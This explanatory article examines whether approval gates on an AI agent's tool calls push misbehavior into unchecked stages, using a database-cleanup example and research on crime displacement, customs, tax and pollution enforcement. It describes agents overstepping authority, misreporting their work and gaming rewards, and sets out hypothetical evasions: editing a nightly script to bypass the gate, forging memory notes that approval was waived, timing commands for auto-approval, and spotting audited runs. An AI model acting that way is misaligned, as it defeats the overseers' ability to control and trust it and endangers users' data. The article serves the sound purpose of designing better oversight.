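# When safety checks at one stage of an AI agent's task push misbehavior into other stages

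## What does it mean for an agent's misbehavior to move from one stage to another?

Displacement occurs when a safety control in one part of an AI agent's task causes more misbehavior in another part. The term comes from criminology, where researchers study whether extra policing on one street sends offenders to the next. It matters for AI because developers and users often concentrate their oversight at one point, most commonly the approval of an agent's actions. If an agent issues fewer forbidden commands once such a control is in place, it may be behaving better, or it may be doing comparable damage in a part of the task that nobody checks. "Misbehavior" here means conduct that breaks an instruction, exceeds the agent's authority or misstates what happened, whether or not the agent has anything like intent.

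### Agents, harnesses and monitors

A language model produces text in response to text. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) distinguishes a model alone, which answers a query in one pass, from an agent, which works toward a goal over many steps. The AI company Anthropic, in *Trustworthy agents in practice*, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until the task is done or it needs a person's input.

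The model cannot open a file or delete a record by itself. It writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool, such as a command line or a database program, and specifies what the tool should do. Software around the model, called the harness, reads the call, runs it and returns the result to the model as new text. The harness also supplies the model's instructions, keeps its memory between steps and enforces its permissions. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, from United Nations University, distinguishes the harness from the environment (the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts) and recommends that institutions evaluate a model and its harness as a pair.

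A monitor is a model, program or person that reviews an agent's behavior and flags or blocks some of it. Anthropic describes two kinds in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. One is a classifier that checks test runs in real time for attempts to escape the testing environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The other reads transcripts after the runs finish, so it can't stop anything, but it can search much more widely.

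A checkpoint is any point in a task where a person or program can inspect, block or penalize what the agent does. An approval gate is a checkpoint that must allow an action before it runs. For instance, users of Anthropic's products can set an action to always run, wait for approval or never run. Coverage is the share of an agent's consequential behavior that at least one checkpoint inspects, and it can be low even when an approval gate is strict.

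### The five stages of a task

Suppose a company asks an agent to merge duplicate records in its customer database, delete accounts that closed more than seven years ago, and report the result. The harness holds every database command until an employee approves it, but nobody reviews the agent's plan, its edits to files in the project folder, or its final report. The risk to the database is realistic. Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that the coding agent Cursor had erased a company's database in nine seconds.

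The agent first reads its inputs, which should include the company's retention policy and the description of each table. It might skip the policy, or it might find a sentence in a customer's comment field that looks like an instruction and obey it. Security researchers call the second failure prompt injection if someone planted the sentence. Skipped reading appears to be common. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of test runs.

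At the next stage, planning, the agent could decide to delete every record that lacks a phone number because that shrinks the table quickly, or it could write a sensible plan and then do something else. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, logs of tool calls and final reports in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. When agents stated a plan, they abandoned 27.7% of its steps on average. Much of this was probably ordinary adjustment, since departures from the plan did not predict whether a developer later had to change the agent's code. Still, because agents depart from their plans, approving a plan does not amount to approving what the agent then does.

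In the example, the gate is at the stage where the agent acts through tools. Misbehavior at this stage would be a command that deletes active accounts or accesses a table outside the request. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38.33% of these episodes, and the severe cases included unauthorized destructive commands.

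Changing stored state means altering files, settings or memory that outlast the step and shape later work. Agents do this through tool calls, just as they do when acting, so the line between the two is partly a convention. In the example, database commands count as acting, and edits to files and memory count as changing stored state. The agent could add a deletion statement to a maintenance script that the company's server runs every night. The records would then disappear without the agent sending a command through the gate. It could also write in its memory file that the employee has waived approval for a certain table, and in a later session it would take the note as fact. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn in *AGENTWARD*, a proposed security design for agents, that unsafe memory updates can turn a single manipulation into a lasting bias.

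The last stage is reporting results, where the agent might write that it checked each deletion against the retention policy when it checked none. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 work reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one case close to the running example, a user complained of missing database tables, and the agent added code and stated that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and met the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after the user challenged the claim, and found that it had been discarding every block of database code because each block began with a comment.

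Even an accurate final report leaves out most of the agent's work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that final reports referred to about one action in eleven. In one of their examples, an agent declared that all tests had passed, but its log contained only text searches through the test files and no test run. These figures on plans and reports should not count as independent confirmations of one another, because Yang and colleagues also drew their sample from SWE-chat, as did Tang and colleagues for part of theirs.

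Other researchers divide the task differently. Zhang and colleagues also use five stages, but theirs begin with loading plug-ins and settings and include no separate stage for reporting, so a false report has no obvious place in their scheme. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) uses seven checkpoints, including one for judging whether a source has authority and another for contact with outside services. None of these divisions implies a fixed order. An agent may read, act and replan dozens of times before it reports.

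Misbehavior can also spread through several stages of a task without being displaced, because displacement requires a safety check to have pushed it from one stage to another. Zhou and colleagues hid malicious content in 328 versions of office tasks and ran them on 20 combinations of model and harness. Of 6,560 runs, 4,461 were unsafe, though 4,344 of those still produced the document the user had asked for. Evidence appeared at two or more of the seven checkpoints in 97.74% of the unsafe runs, but the exact percentage deserves some caution because the researchers assigned evidence to checkpoints by rule, without blinded human validation. The pattern is easy to explain, since a single instruction planted in a file can affect what the agent reads, then its plan, and finally lead it to run a harmful command. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the place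 where a failure becomes visible from the place where its cause entered.

### Three histories behind one audit

Suppose the company now audits 1,000 cleanups that ran with the approval gate in place. It finds 10 forbidden commands that got through and 60 violations elsewhere, in plans, file edits and reports. At least three explanations fit these numbers.

The gate may have caused some of the violations at other stages, which is displacement. Those stages may instead have been just as unsafe before the gate existed, which is residual misbehavior. Or the company may have added new logging along with the gate, so the audit finds violations that earlier audits missed. The invented counts below, per 1,000 cleanups, give an example of each explanation.

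| History | Forbidden commands, without gate → with gate | Violations elsewhere, without gate → with gate | Violations elsewhere that the company recorded, without gate → with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 50 → 10 | 30 → 60 | 30 → 60 |
| Residual misbehavior | 50 → 10 | 60 → 60 | 60 → 60 |
| Revealed by new logging | 50 → 10 | 60 → 60 | 30 → 60 |

An audit taken only after the gate was added cannot distinguish between the rows, since all of them end at 10 and 60. Older records can help identify residual misbehavior, where the recorded number stays flat, but they cannot separate the other two histories, because the company's files show a rise from 30 to 60 in both. The histories can also mix. In the displacement row, 30 of the 60 violations would have happened without the gate, and the gate caused only the other 30.

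Revealed misbehavior is a serious possibility in any real record of AI failures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database, the first being that somebody can detect the harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) makes a similar point about the figures that AI companies publish, since companies that invest more in detection find more violations. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real-world systems during security testing. The company had reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs, according to Axios in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A search on that scale can add many incidents to the record even if misbehavior has not become more common.

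Changes over time can also be mistaken for displacement. Between one audit and the next, the company may have switched to a newer model or given the agent harder tasks, so violations elsewhere might have doubled even without the gate. The company needs to know how the same agent would have behaved on the same tasks, over the same period, without the gate. It can approximate this by randomly assigning cleanups to run with or without the gate on copies of the database, and by inspecting every stage equally closely in both groups. Formal measures of displacement start from that comparison.

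In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, false self-reports made up a growing share of developer complaints from February 2025 to April 2026, while the overall rate of complaints per message fell. This trend doesn't establish that misbehavior moved from code into reports, because a share can grow while the count shrinks. If false reports fall from 20 among 100 complaints to 15 among 50, their share rises from 20% to 30%. The growth was also not statistically significant when the researchers looked separately at agents inside code editors and agents on the command line. And because an episode entered the data only when a developer objected, the share would also have risen if developers had learned to distrust reports and objected to them more often.

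### Reward and reward hacking

Developers can also apply controls before anyone uses an agent, through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that behavior with higher rewards becomes more likely. Tang and colleagues describe two common sources of the reward. Developers can ask people to compare answers, or they can use a program that checks the outcome, for example by running tests on code the model wrote. In either case, the algorithm uses only the reward to adjust the model, so a false sentence in the final report doesn't lower the reward if the scoring procedure doesn't examine reports.

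Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats it as closely related to specification gaming, the broader habit of meeting an objective as written while missing its purpose. If the database cleanup is scored by the number of duplicates left, the agent can get a perfect score by merging records properly, by deleting both copies of each duplicated record, or by editing the script that counts duplicates. The problem remains when scores are based on human judgment. Developers usually train a second model to predict what people would prefer, and the agent's model often learns to exploit that predictor's mistakes, as *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains.

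Reward hacking is a kind of misbehavior, while displacement is a change in where misbehavior happens. Either can occur without the other, but both occur when developers penalize one exploit and the model learns a different one. Tang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a related explanation for the growing share of false reports: current rewards may favor correct code and finished tasks, while honesty about the work is harder to score.

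### Violations at the gate and total harm

A fall from 50 forbidden commands to 10 is an improvement for the company, but it doesn't show that total harm fell. Total harm also depends on what happens in the plan, the files and the report, and on how much damage each violation does. Severity varies widely. In about nine in ten of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, developers lost only effort or trust, while 11 episodes caused hard-to-reverse damage to a system.

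In the displacement row of the table, the gate lowers the total from 80 violations to 70, which reduces harm if all violations are equally harmful. But if a violation elsewhere does twice the damage of a forbidden command, perhaps because nobody notices a bad script for weeks, the gate raises total harm from 110 units to 130, counting each forbidden command as one unit.

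## What has research on crime displacement found?

Criminologists have studied displacement since at least the 1970s. In most evaluations of local crime prevention, crime fell at the guarded place without an equal rise nearby, and often it fell nearby as well. A very large experiment in Bogotá suggests the opposite. Researchers have looked less often for changes in method or type of offense than for changes of place, although changes in method and offense are the closest parallels to an agent whose misbehavior moves from one stage of a task to another.

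### Six types of displacement

Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), credit Reppetto with first describing five types of displacement in 1976: offenders may change the place, time, target, method or type of crime. Barr and Pease added a sixth in 1990, in which a new offender takes up the opportunity left by an arrested one. The table pairs each type with an invented parallel from the database cleanup, where only database commands need approval.

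| Type | Example from crime | Parallel in the database cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Dealers leave a patrolled corner for the next block | The agent runs the deletion on a linked database that has no gate |
| Time | Robbers wait until a patrol shift ends | The agent holds the command until an hour when the harness approves commands automatically |
| Target | A burglar passes a house with new locks and enters the one next door | The agent leaves the protected customer table alone and deletes from an unprotected one |
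| Method | A burglar shut out of a back alley enters by the front | The agent writes the deletion into the nightly maintenance script |
| Offense | A burglar takes up shoplifting | The agent leaves the duplicates in place and reports that it merged them |
| Offender | A new dealer replaces one the police arrested | A second agent with wider permissions runs the command |

Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield reported in 2004 on a scheme that blocked access to the backs of houses. Burglars then came in through the front more often, but only after a delay, so an evaluation that stopped early would have missed the change of method. Crime in the area still fell substantially.

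One control can also displace some offenses while reducing others in places and at times it doesn't cover. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) describes a police operation in Newark, New Jersey. Shootings and aggravated assaults fell in the surrounding blocks and during the hours when the operation was not running, but there was evidence that robbery had moved to those blocks and hours.

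Displacement doesn't always cancel the benefit of a control. Barr and Pease call displacement benign when the new crimes are less serious than the ones they replace, and malign when the new pattern is worse. In the cleanup, a shift from forbidden commands to bad scripts that go unnoticed for weeks would be malign.

### Why crime might move, and why it might not

The simplest argument for displacement assumes that some people are set on committing a certain amount of crime, so a lock or a patrol changes where they commit it but not how much. Clarke and Weisburd trace the old belief that displacement is inevitable to this emphasis on the offender's disposition.

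Displacement is also possible if offenders merely weigh the reward of a crime against its risk and effort, as the rational choice perspective holds. On this view, when a control blocks one opportunity, they take the next-best one if it still seems worthwhile, so how much crime moves depends on the alternatives. After Germany required motorcyclists to wear helmets, motorcycle thefts fell, presumably because a thief riding off without a helmet was easy to spot. Thefts of cars and bicycles did not rise substantially. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that neither offers the thrill of a motorcycle, and that cars may be harder to steal.

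An offender also has to find another target. Most offenders know the areas around their home, their work and the routes between them, and looking further takes effort and brings unfamiliar risks. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a book published in 1984, only 43% said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

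Clarke and Weisburd argued that a control can even reduce crime in places it doesn't cover. They called this effect diffusion of benefits and defined it to include people, offenses and times outside the control as well as places. They proposed two mechanisms, deterrence and discouragement.

Deterrence spreads when offenders overestimate how much a control covers. In the north of England, vandalism fell sharply across a fleet of 80 double-decker buses, although only two had live cameras and another three had dummy cameras. Organizers had taken a camera bus around local schools, and the capture of several young vandals had attracted publicity. Pupils knew about the cameras but not which buses carried them. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes a similar result at a university, where thefts and vandalism in the parking lots fell from 138 to 65 in the year after a camera was installed,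 with an equal drop in the one lot the camera did not cover.

Discouragement works by making crime harder or less rewarding, even if the risk of arrest stays the same. On one British housing estate, burglars often broke into homes to steal coins from gas and electricity meters. The meters were removed only from homes that had already been burgled, but the risk of burglary fell across the estate. Burglars could no longer count on finding a coin meter in a house they picked at random.

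These cases show that diffusion can happen, but not how often. Clarke and Weisburd did not attempt a systematic review, because earlier researchers had come across diffusion without setting out to measure it.

### What the systematic reviews found

Later researchers did measure displacement, usually by counting crimes before and after an intervention in the treated area, a surrounding "catchment" area where displaced crime would be likely to appear, and a control area farther away. If crime in the catchment area rises relative to the control area, some crime may have moved there from the treated area, and if it falls, the intervention's benefits may have spread there.

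Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, reviewed 44 studies of policing that concentrated on small areas. Only 16 reported enough data on the treated, catchment and control areas to be included in the meta-analysis, which pooled their results statistically. Abt, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Crime, place, policy, and politics*, give the pooled effect in the treated areas as a ratio of 1.39, with a confidence interval from 1.22 to 1.59. For example, the ratio would be 1.39 if crimes in a treated area fell from 100 to 72 while the control area stayed level. In the surrounding catchment areas, the average change was in the direction of diffusion but was not statistically significant. Bowers and colleagues also compared raw counts in 36 studies and found that crime fell in most catchment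 areas. That comparison did not require a control area, so a general decline in crime could have produced the same pattern.

Studies that check only a block or two around a treated area could miss crime that moves farther away. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep and colleagues, 2014) therefore reviewed interventions in larger areas, such as neighborhoods and cities. The review found 43 quasi-experiments, which compare treated and untreated areas without random assignment, and pooled the results of 20. Crime fell significantly in the treated areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall.

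Guerette and Bowers had reached a similar result in 2009 for situational prevention, which uses measures such as locks, lighting and cameras to make crime harder or riskier. Across 102 evaluations, they found signs of displacement in 26% of the tests that looked for it and of diffusion in 27%.

The 2019 review by Braga and colleagues covers 65 studies of hot spots policing, in which officers concentrate on small places with a lot of crime. The studies, 27 of them randomized, contain 78 separate tests. Researchers had checked for displacement or diffusion in 46 of these tests, and Braga and colleagues could pool 40. The results pointed toward diffusion in 29 of the pooled tests and toward displacement in 11. Only a foot-patrol experiment in Philadelphia showed statistically significant displacement, and its patrols still prevented more violent crime than they displaced.

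On average, crime also fell in nearby areas, a small but statistically significant effect of 0.086 standard deviations. Abt and colleagues argue that effects in standard deviations are hard to compare across studies of places, because they depend on how each researcher divides up space and time. The direction of this result is therefore more informative than its size.

Newer reviews agree that displacement is limited. Abt and colleagues examined 17 systematic reviews of place-based crime prevention and concluded that these strategies do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. However, five of the 15 street-lighting studies that measured displacement reported some. Braga, Schnell and Welsh (2024), in *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, reviewed 59 tests of policing aimed at social and physical disorder and found significant reductions in crime that extended into surrounding areas.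 Many of the same studies appear in several of these reviews, so the reviews do not independently confirm one another.

Few of the original studies focused mainly on displacement. An exception is a study from Jersey City, New Jersey, first published in 2006 and reprinted as *Does crime just move around the corner?* (2026). Police cracked down on a drug market and a prostitution market but left the neighboring catchment areas alone. Researchers made more than 6,000 observations of 20 minutes each in the target and catchment areas, and also did interviews and fieldwork. Neither market moved into the catchment areas. Some offenders said that other people controlled the nearby territory and that working there would be dangerous.

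### The Bogotá experiment

The strongest counter-evidence comes from Bogotá, Colombia. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 street segments (stretches of street between two intersections) to extra policing, better municipal services such as lighting and clean-up, both, or neither. For eight months, police patrolled 756 of the segments for 77 minutes a day on top of the usual 92. By comparison, the median hot spots study has fewer than 30 hot spots in each group.

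With so many treated streets close together, crime could easily move onto the control streets, which would make the treatment look more effective than it was. The researchers therefore sorted untreated streets by distance from treated ones, tested for spillovers at each distance, and used the unaffected streets for comparison.

They estimated that the program prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, while crime in the city as a whole rose by about 800, or 2%. The fall on the treated streets was not statistically significant, and the 90% confidence interval for the citywide change included zero. The estimates imply that about 900 crimes appeared elsewhere, or about nine for each one prevented, but this ratio is too uncertain to use.

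Blattman and colleagues' firmer result, in the version published in 2021, rules out a reduction in total crime of more than 2%. That excludes a large diffusion of benefits but does not establish displacement. If 800 crimes are 2% of the city's total, then 100 prevented crimes are about 0.25%, so the reduction would have been well under the limit even if no crime had moved.

The results also differed by type of crime. The researchers estimated that, across treated and nearby streets combined, property crimes rose by 990 and violent crimes fell by 177. The fall in violent crime was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two categories was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a sustained motive are more likely to move than crimes of passion. A patrol may prevent a fight altogether, but someone who wants money still has a reason to steal after it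 passes.

Braga and colleagues included an earlier version of the experiment in their review. They objected that the treated and control streets were so close that contamination seemed very likely, and that the outcome measures mixed violent robberies with property crime. The sorting by distance partly answers the first objection. The second weakens the contrast between property and violent crime, the part of the study most relevant to which offenders move and which give up.

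Blattman and colleagues cite a large trial in Medellín that, like the one in Bogotá, found small direct effects and no beneficial spillovers, though with wide margins of error. In Mexico, drug trafficking moved to neighboring municipalities when enforcement increased. In India, drunk drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other roads.

### Is displacement seldom total?

Weisburd and Green reported in the mid-1990s that researchers agreed displacement is "seldom total and often inconsequential". Later reviews support this for crimes of the same type near the intervention. However, the review *Hot spots policing* notes that researchers have little evidence about displacement to places farther away, or about types of displacement other than a change of place.

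In the 102 evaluations Guerette and Bowers reviewed, only 5% of the checks for displacement looked for crime moving to a different time, and 14% looked for a change of target. Displacement appeared in 36% of the checks for time and 33% of those for target, compared with 23% of those for place. Researchers may have looked for changes of time and target mainly where they expected them, so the higher rates may not be typical. Guerette and Bowers also found 49 checks for a change of method, but judged most of the studies poorly designed to detect one.

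Displaced crime can also be too scattered to detect. Suppose a patrol prevents 30 crimes on one street, and all 30 reappear across 300 nearby streets that normally have 1,500 crimes between them. The count on those streets rises by only 2%, well within the normal variation from year to year. Detection is even harder if the offenders also switch to other types of crime. Clarke and Weisburd quote Pease's argument that if some burglars turned to robbery, some to check fraud and some to drug dealing, even total displacement would be impossible to detect.

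Pooling many studies gives a more precise estimate, but perhaps not precise enough. Blattman and colleagues argue that the combined margin of error of the earlier hot spots studies almost certainly still includes large harmful spillovers. Of the nine better-quality studies they counted with more than 15 control units, six reported diffusion and three reported harmful spillovers. Nine studies are too few to settle how often displacement occurs.

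### From offenders to software agents

An agent that moves its misbehavior to another stage of a task usually changes its method or its offense. For example, it might edit a script instead of sending a command, or write a false report instead of deleting a record. Criminologists have studied both kinds of change less than changes of place. The averages that show little displacement mostly measure whether the same crimes moved to nearby streets, so they offer little basis for predicting how much an agent's misbehavior would move.

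The theories are more useful than the averages because they include the conditions that make displacement likely. Offenders tend to move when they have a lasting motive and a comparable alternative within reach, and both conditions often hold in an agent's task. If the company has told the agent to clear out old accounts, the agent still has that goal after the gate blocks a command. The agent can also find alternatives more easily than a burglar, who has to travel, learn an unfamiliar street and risk arrest with each attempt. An agent can list the files in a project folder and try several approaches within minutes.

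Sometimes an agent has no reason to keep trying after its misbehavior is blocked. If it misreads a table name and tries to delete active accounts, refusing the command may be enough, since the task doesn't require those deletions. A gate that mostly catches careless errors would then displace little misbehavior, and less than a gate that blocks the quickest way to finish the job. This prediction is extrapolated from human behavior, and only experiments on agents can test it.

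The comparison is weakest on deterrence. The pupils on the buses feared getting caught and did not know where the cameras were. An agent that starts each task afresh has no record of a refusal in an earlier task unless the harness stores one or developers train the model on the episode, and a refused command may waste only one step. Its instructions may also list exactly which commands need approval, which removes the uncertainty that protected the other 75 buses. A company could restore some of that uncertainty with random checks, but the results would need some way to influence the agent's later behavior.

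Discouragement may apply better to AI agents because it doesn't depend on fear. An agent with a limited number of steps might stop and ask the employee for help if every alternative is slow or likely to fail. But a gate on database commands doesn't create that situation, because it leaves the maintenance script as easy to edit as before.

Offenders also differ in what they know and what they will risk, while a company may run thousands of copies of the same model. If one copy finds a way around the gate, other copies with the same tools and instructions will probably find it too. A rare bypass could therefore become common much faster than a new burglary technique.

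The closest parallel among the policing studies may be the checkpoints in India. Drivers were already on their way somewhere and could easily take another road to avoid a checkpoint. Even so, nighttime accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25%, according to Braga and colleagues.

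## What happens when enforcement covers only one step of a process?

Economists have studied customs systems, tax returns and pollution rules in which an authority checks only one step. These cases resemble an approval gate in an AI agent's task more than police patrols do, because the firm being checked keeps the same goal and can often reach it another way within the same process. In two of the cases, displacement may have canceled most or all of the check's benefit, a much larger share than the policing reviews found on average.

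### Customs inspections in the Philippines

Importers to the Philippines owed duty as a percentage of the value of their goods, so they could save money by understating that value. The government hired private inspectors to check the value and tariff category of shipments before they left certain countries. Shipments declared at less than $5,000 were exempt from inspection, so smugglers split large shipments into small ones. In 1990 the government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May and to $500 in November, both times without warning.

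Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, traced where the imports went. After the first change, shipments declared at between $500 and $2,500 rose sharply, then fell once those shipments also required inspection. Meanwhile, more goods went to export processing zones, where licensed manufacturers could import materials without duty or inspection. Smugglers could divert goods from these zones into the domestic market.

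The inspections covered imports from only nine Asian economies, so Yang compared changes in those imports with changes in imports from everywhere else. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected both groups equally.

| Share of import value | Inspected economies, before → after | Other countries, before → after | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
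| Shipments declared at $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% → 3.7% | 1.9% → 1.9% | −1.4 points |
| Shipments to export processing zones | 4.9% → 9.1% | 5.2% → 5.7% | +3.7 points |

In Yang's main estimates, which give each country and product its pre-reform weight, the targeted shipments fell by 1.7 percentage points of imports and shipments to the zones rose by 2.7 points. The displaced share, which is the rise elsewhere divided by the fall at the guarded step, is about 1.6. A value above 1 would mean that the control increased total duty avoidance, but this estimate is too imprecise to establish that. The combined use of all the routes Yang could observe rose by 1 point, with a standard error of 1.3 points, so the data are consistent with no change or a modest fall in total avoidance.

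Some of the shift may have been legal, since a manufacturer could move its factory into a zone and stop owing duty on its materials. But Yang could not observe smuggling that bypassed customs altogether, so total displacement may have been larger. Yang estimates that the reform cost the government a net $36.8 million by February 1992, because inspection fees and lost duty on goods sent to the zones far exceeded the gains.

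Total smuggling can rise because the routes have different costs. In Yang's model, an importer who would owe *T* in duty and smuggles a share *s* of its goods gains *Ts − cs² − F*. Here *c* sets how quickly the risk and expense grow with the share smuggled, and *F* is the fixed cost of setting up the route. The most profitable share to smuggle is *T/2c*, which earns the importer *T²/4c − F*.

Suppose an importer would owe $10,000. Splitting shipments has no fixed cost and a *c* of $10,000, so the importer would smuggle half its goods that way and gain $2,500. Using a zone has a fixed cost of $2,000 and a *c* of $6,250, so the importer would smuggle 80% of its goods but gain only $2,000. It therefore chooses to split shipments. If tougher inspections double the *c* of splitting, the gain from splitting drops to $1,250, so the importer switches to the zone and smuggles 80% of its goods instead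 of 50%.

An importer that owes only $5,000 would lose money by setting up in a zone. It keeps splitting shipments but smuggles half as much as before, so the same control reduces one firm's smuggling and increases another's. Consistent with this prediction, displacement was greater for products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes. For paper products, a tariff 10 percentage points higher would have moved a further 1.6% of imports to the zones. The link to tariffs also suggests that importers were avoiding duty, not merely inspection delays.

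### One verified line on a tax return

Firms in Ecuador pay tax on profit, which is revenue minus costs, so they can lower their tax by underreporting revenue or overreporting costs. The tax authority could check revenue against customers' purchase records, card sales and customs data. It had similar records for some costs but needed a full audit to verify the rest.

In 2011 and 2012 the authority e-mailed nearly 8,000 firms' notices saying that the revenue on an earlier return was too low and asking for an amendment. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal compared each firm's return before and after the message in *Dodging the Taxman* (2017). The tax years were over, so the firms could change only what they reported, not what they had earned or spent. Firms that received no message seldom amended their returns, and their revenue, costs and tax did not change significantly as a group.

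Between 11% and 19% of firms that were sent a message filed an amendment, depending on the round. In the two rounds where the message stated the authority's own revenue figure, firms that raised their reported revenue closed 93 cents of each dollar of the gap between their figure and the authority's, and more than a third of amending firms matched the authority's figure exactly. But across all rounds, firms also added 96 cents of costs for each dollar of added revenue. Taxable profit rose by less than 4 cents per dollar of the gap. Firms most often changed the line "Other Administrative Costs", which is one of the hardest to verify.

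Some of the added costs may have been real costs that firms had left out of their original returns. According to Carrillo and colleagues, auditors look for firms with suspiciously low profit relative to revenue, so a firm that hides revenue has a reason to hide costs too and appear smaller than it is. In 26% of all returns, reported costs were below the amount shown in other parties' records. The 96 cents is therefore not a precise measure of how much misreporting shifted from revenue to costs.

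But honest correction probably doesn't explain all of these changes. Of the notified firms, 28% had originally reported no revenue. If firms had forgotten part of their business, that part should have been about as profitable as the rest, but Carrillo and colleagues found no correlation between the profit rates of the two parts. Added costs also closely matched added revenue, which suggests that firms chose the costs they reported to keep their tax bills low.

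The messages brought in about $2 million in tax. If the amending firms in the last two rounds had matched the authority's revenue figures and changed nothing else, they would have owed about $23 million more. A company could make the same mistake with an agent's final report if it verified only the number of records merged. The agent might then report that number accurately and make its false claims in sentences that nobody checks.

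### Air quality on a published schedule

A check can also run only some of the time. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires counties to keep fine particle pollution below national limits, and those that exceed them face stricter factory permits and can lose highway funding. Daily sampling costs about twice as much as sampling every sixth day, so the EPA lets many sites sample every sixth day. It publishes the sampling dates before the year begins.

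Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that sampled the air once every six days. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Little else that affects air quality runs on a six-day cycle, so the sampling schedule is the likely cause. There was no such gap around sites that sampled every day, and the gap disappeared where a six-day site closed. It exceeded 7% when the county's average reading in the previous month had been above the annual limit.

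Zou found little evidence that polluters moved their emissions from monitored days to unmonitored ones. When a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days it would have sampled and hardly changed on the others, relative to sites in the same state that stayed open. Polluters had apparently cut emissions on monitored days without making up for it later. The pollution on unmonitored days therefore looks more like residual misbehavior, which would have occurred without the monitor, than displacement.

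Even without displacement, the schedule distorted the EPA's measurements. If the five unmonitored days in each six-day cycle are 1.6% dirtier than the monitored day, the readings understate average pollution by about 1.3%. When the county is closest to violating the standard, the gap is 7% and the readings understate the average by more than 5%.

Local governments, which bear some of the penalties and see the recent readings, may have helped to coordinate the cuts. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely to begin a public air quality warning, which urges residents to drive less and save energy. But Zou estimates that the schedule influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings, which is too few to explain the whole gap.

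More frequent sampling seems to help. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou still detected a response at such sites far from a daily monitor. *Informed Enforcement* reports that real-time monitors in China led officials to take more action against local polluters and reduced total pollution. A company that audits every sixth database cleanup would get misleadingly good results if the agent could tell which cleanups the company audits.

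### Metal detectors and other forms of terrorism

Airport metal detectors guard against one form of attack. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) uses quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 to test whether other forms increased. Its statistical model predicts each type of attack from the past levels of all types and estimates how much the number of attacks changed when a policy began.

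Skyjackings and diplomatic incidents fell after airports installed metal detectors. But kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold people inside, increased. It is plausible that groups changed methods, because a group that takes hostages to win concessions or publicity can do so without an airplane. The fall in diplomatic incidents is closer to a diffusion of benefits, in which enforcement also reduces offenses it doesn't target.

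This evidence is weaker than Yang's because the study had no untreated group for comparison, so something else that changed at about the same time could have contributed to the rise in other attacks. The study also doesn't show whether metal detectors reduced terrorism overall, because that depends on how one weighs an assassination against a skyjacking. In an earlier comparison of four antiterrorism policies, Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) judged metal detectors the most successful.

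### Hidden and visible protection

A visible lock or alarm may protect one car by leading the thief to steal another instead. Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car, and if the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow its signal. Because thieves can't tell which cars have one, it doesn't make the owner's car any less likely to be stolen than others nearby.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack became available, while other crimes did not change appreciably. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), puts the effect in central cities at one fewer theft a year for every three transmitters installed. Most of the benefit went to other car owners, with less than a tenth going to the people who paid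 for Lojack.

Car theft in Boston fell by 50% after Lojack arrived, according to the same summary. The transmitters may not account for all of that fall, since crime was changing quickly then for many reasons.

Five years after Lojack entered a market, only about 2% of cars there had its transmitter. Someone who steals one car therefore faces a small risk, but a business that dismantles stolen cars and sells the parts faces a larger one. If the business takes in 50 cars a year at random, the chance that at least one has a transmitter is about 64%, and one signal can lead the police to the whole operation. In Los Angeles, the police used Lojack to break up 53 such businesses.

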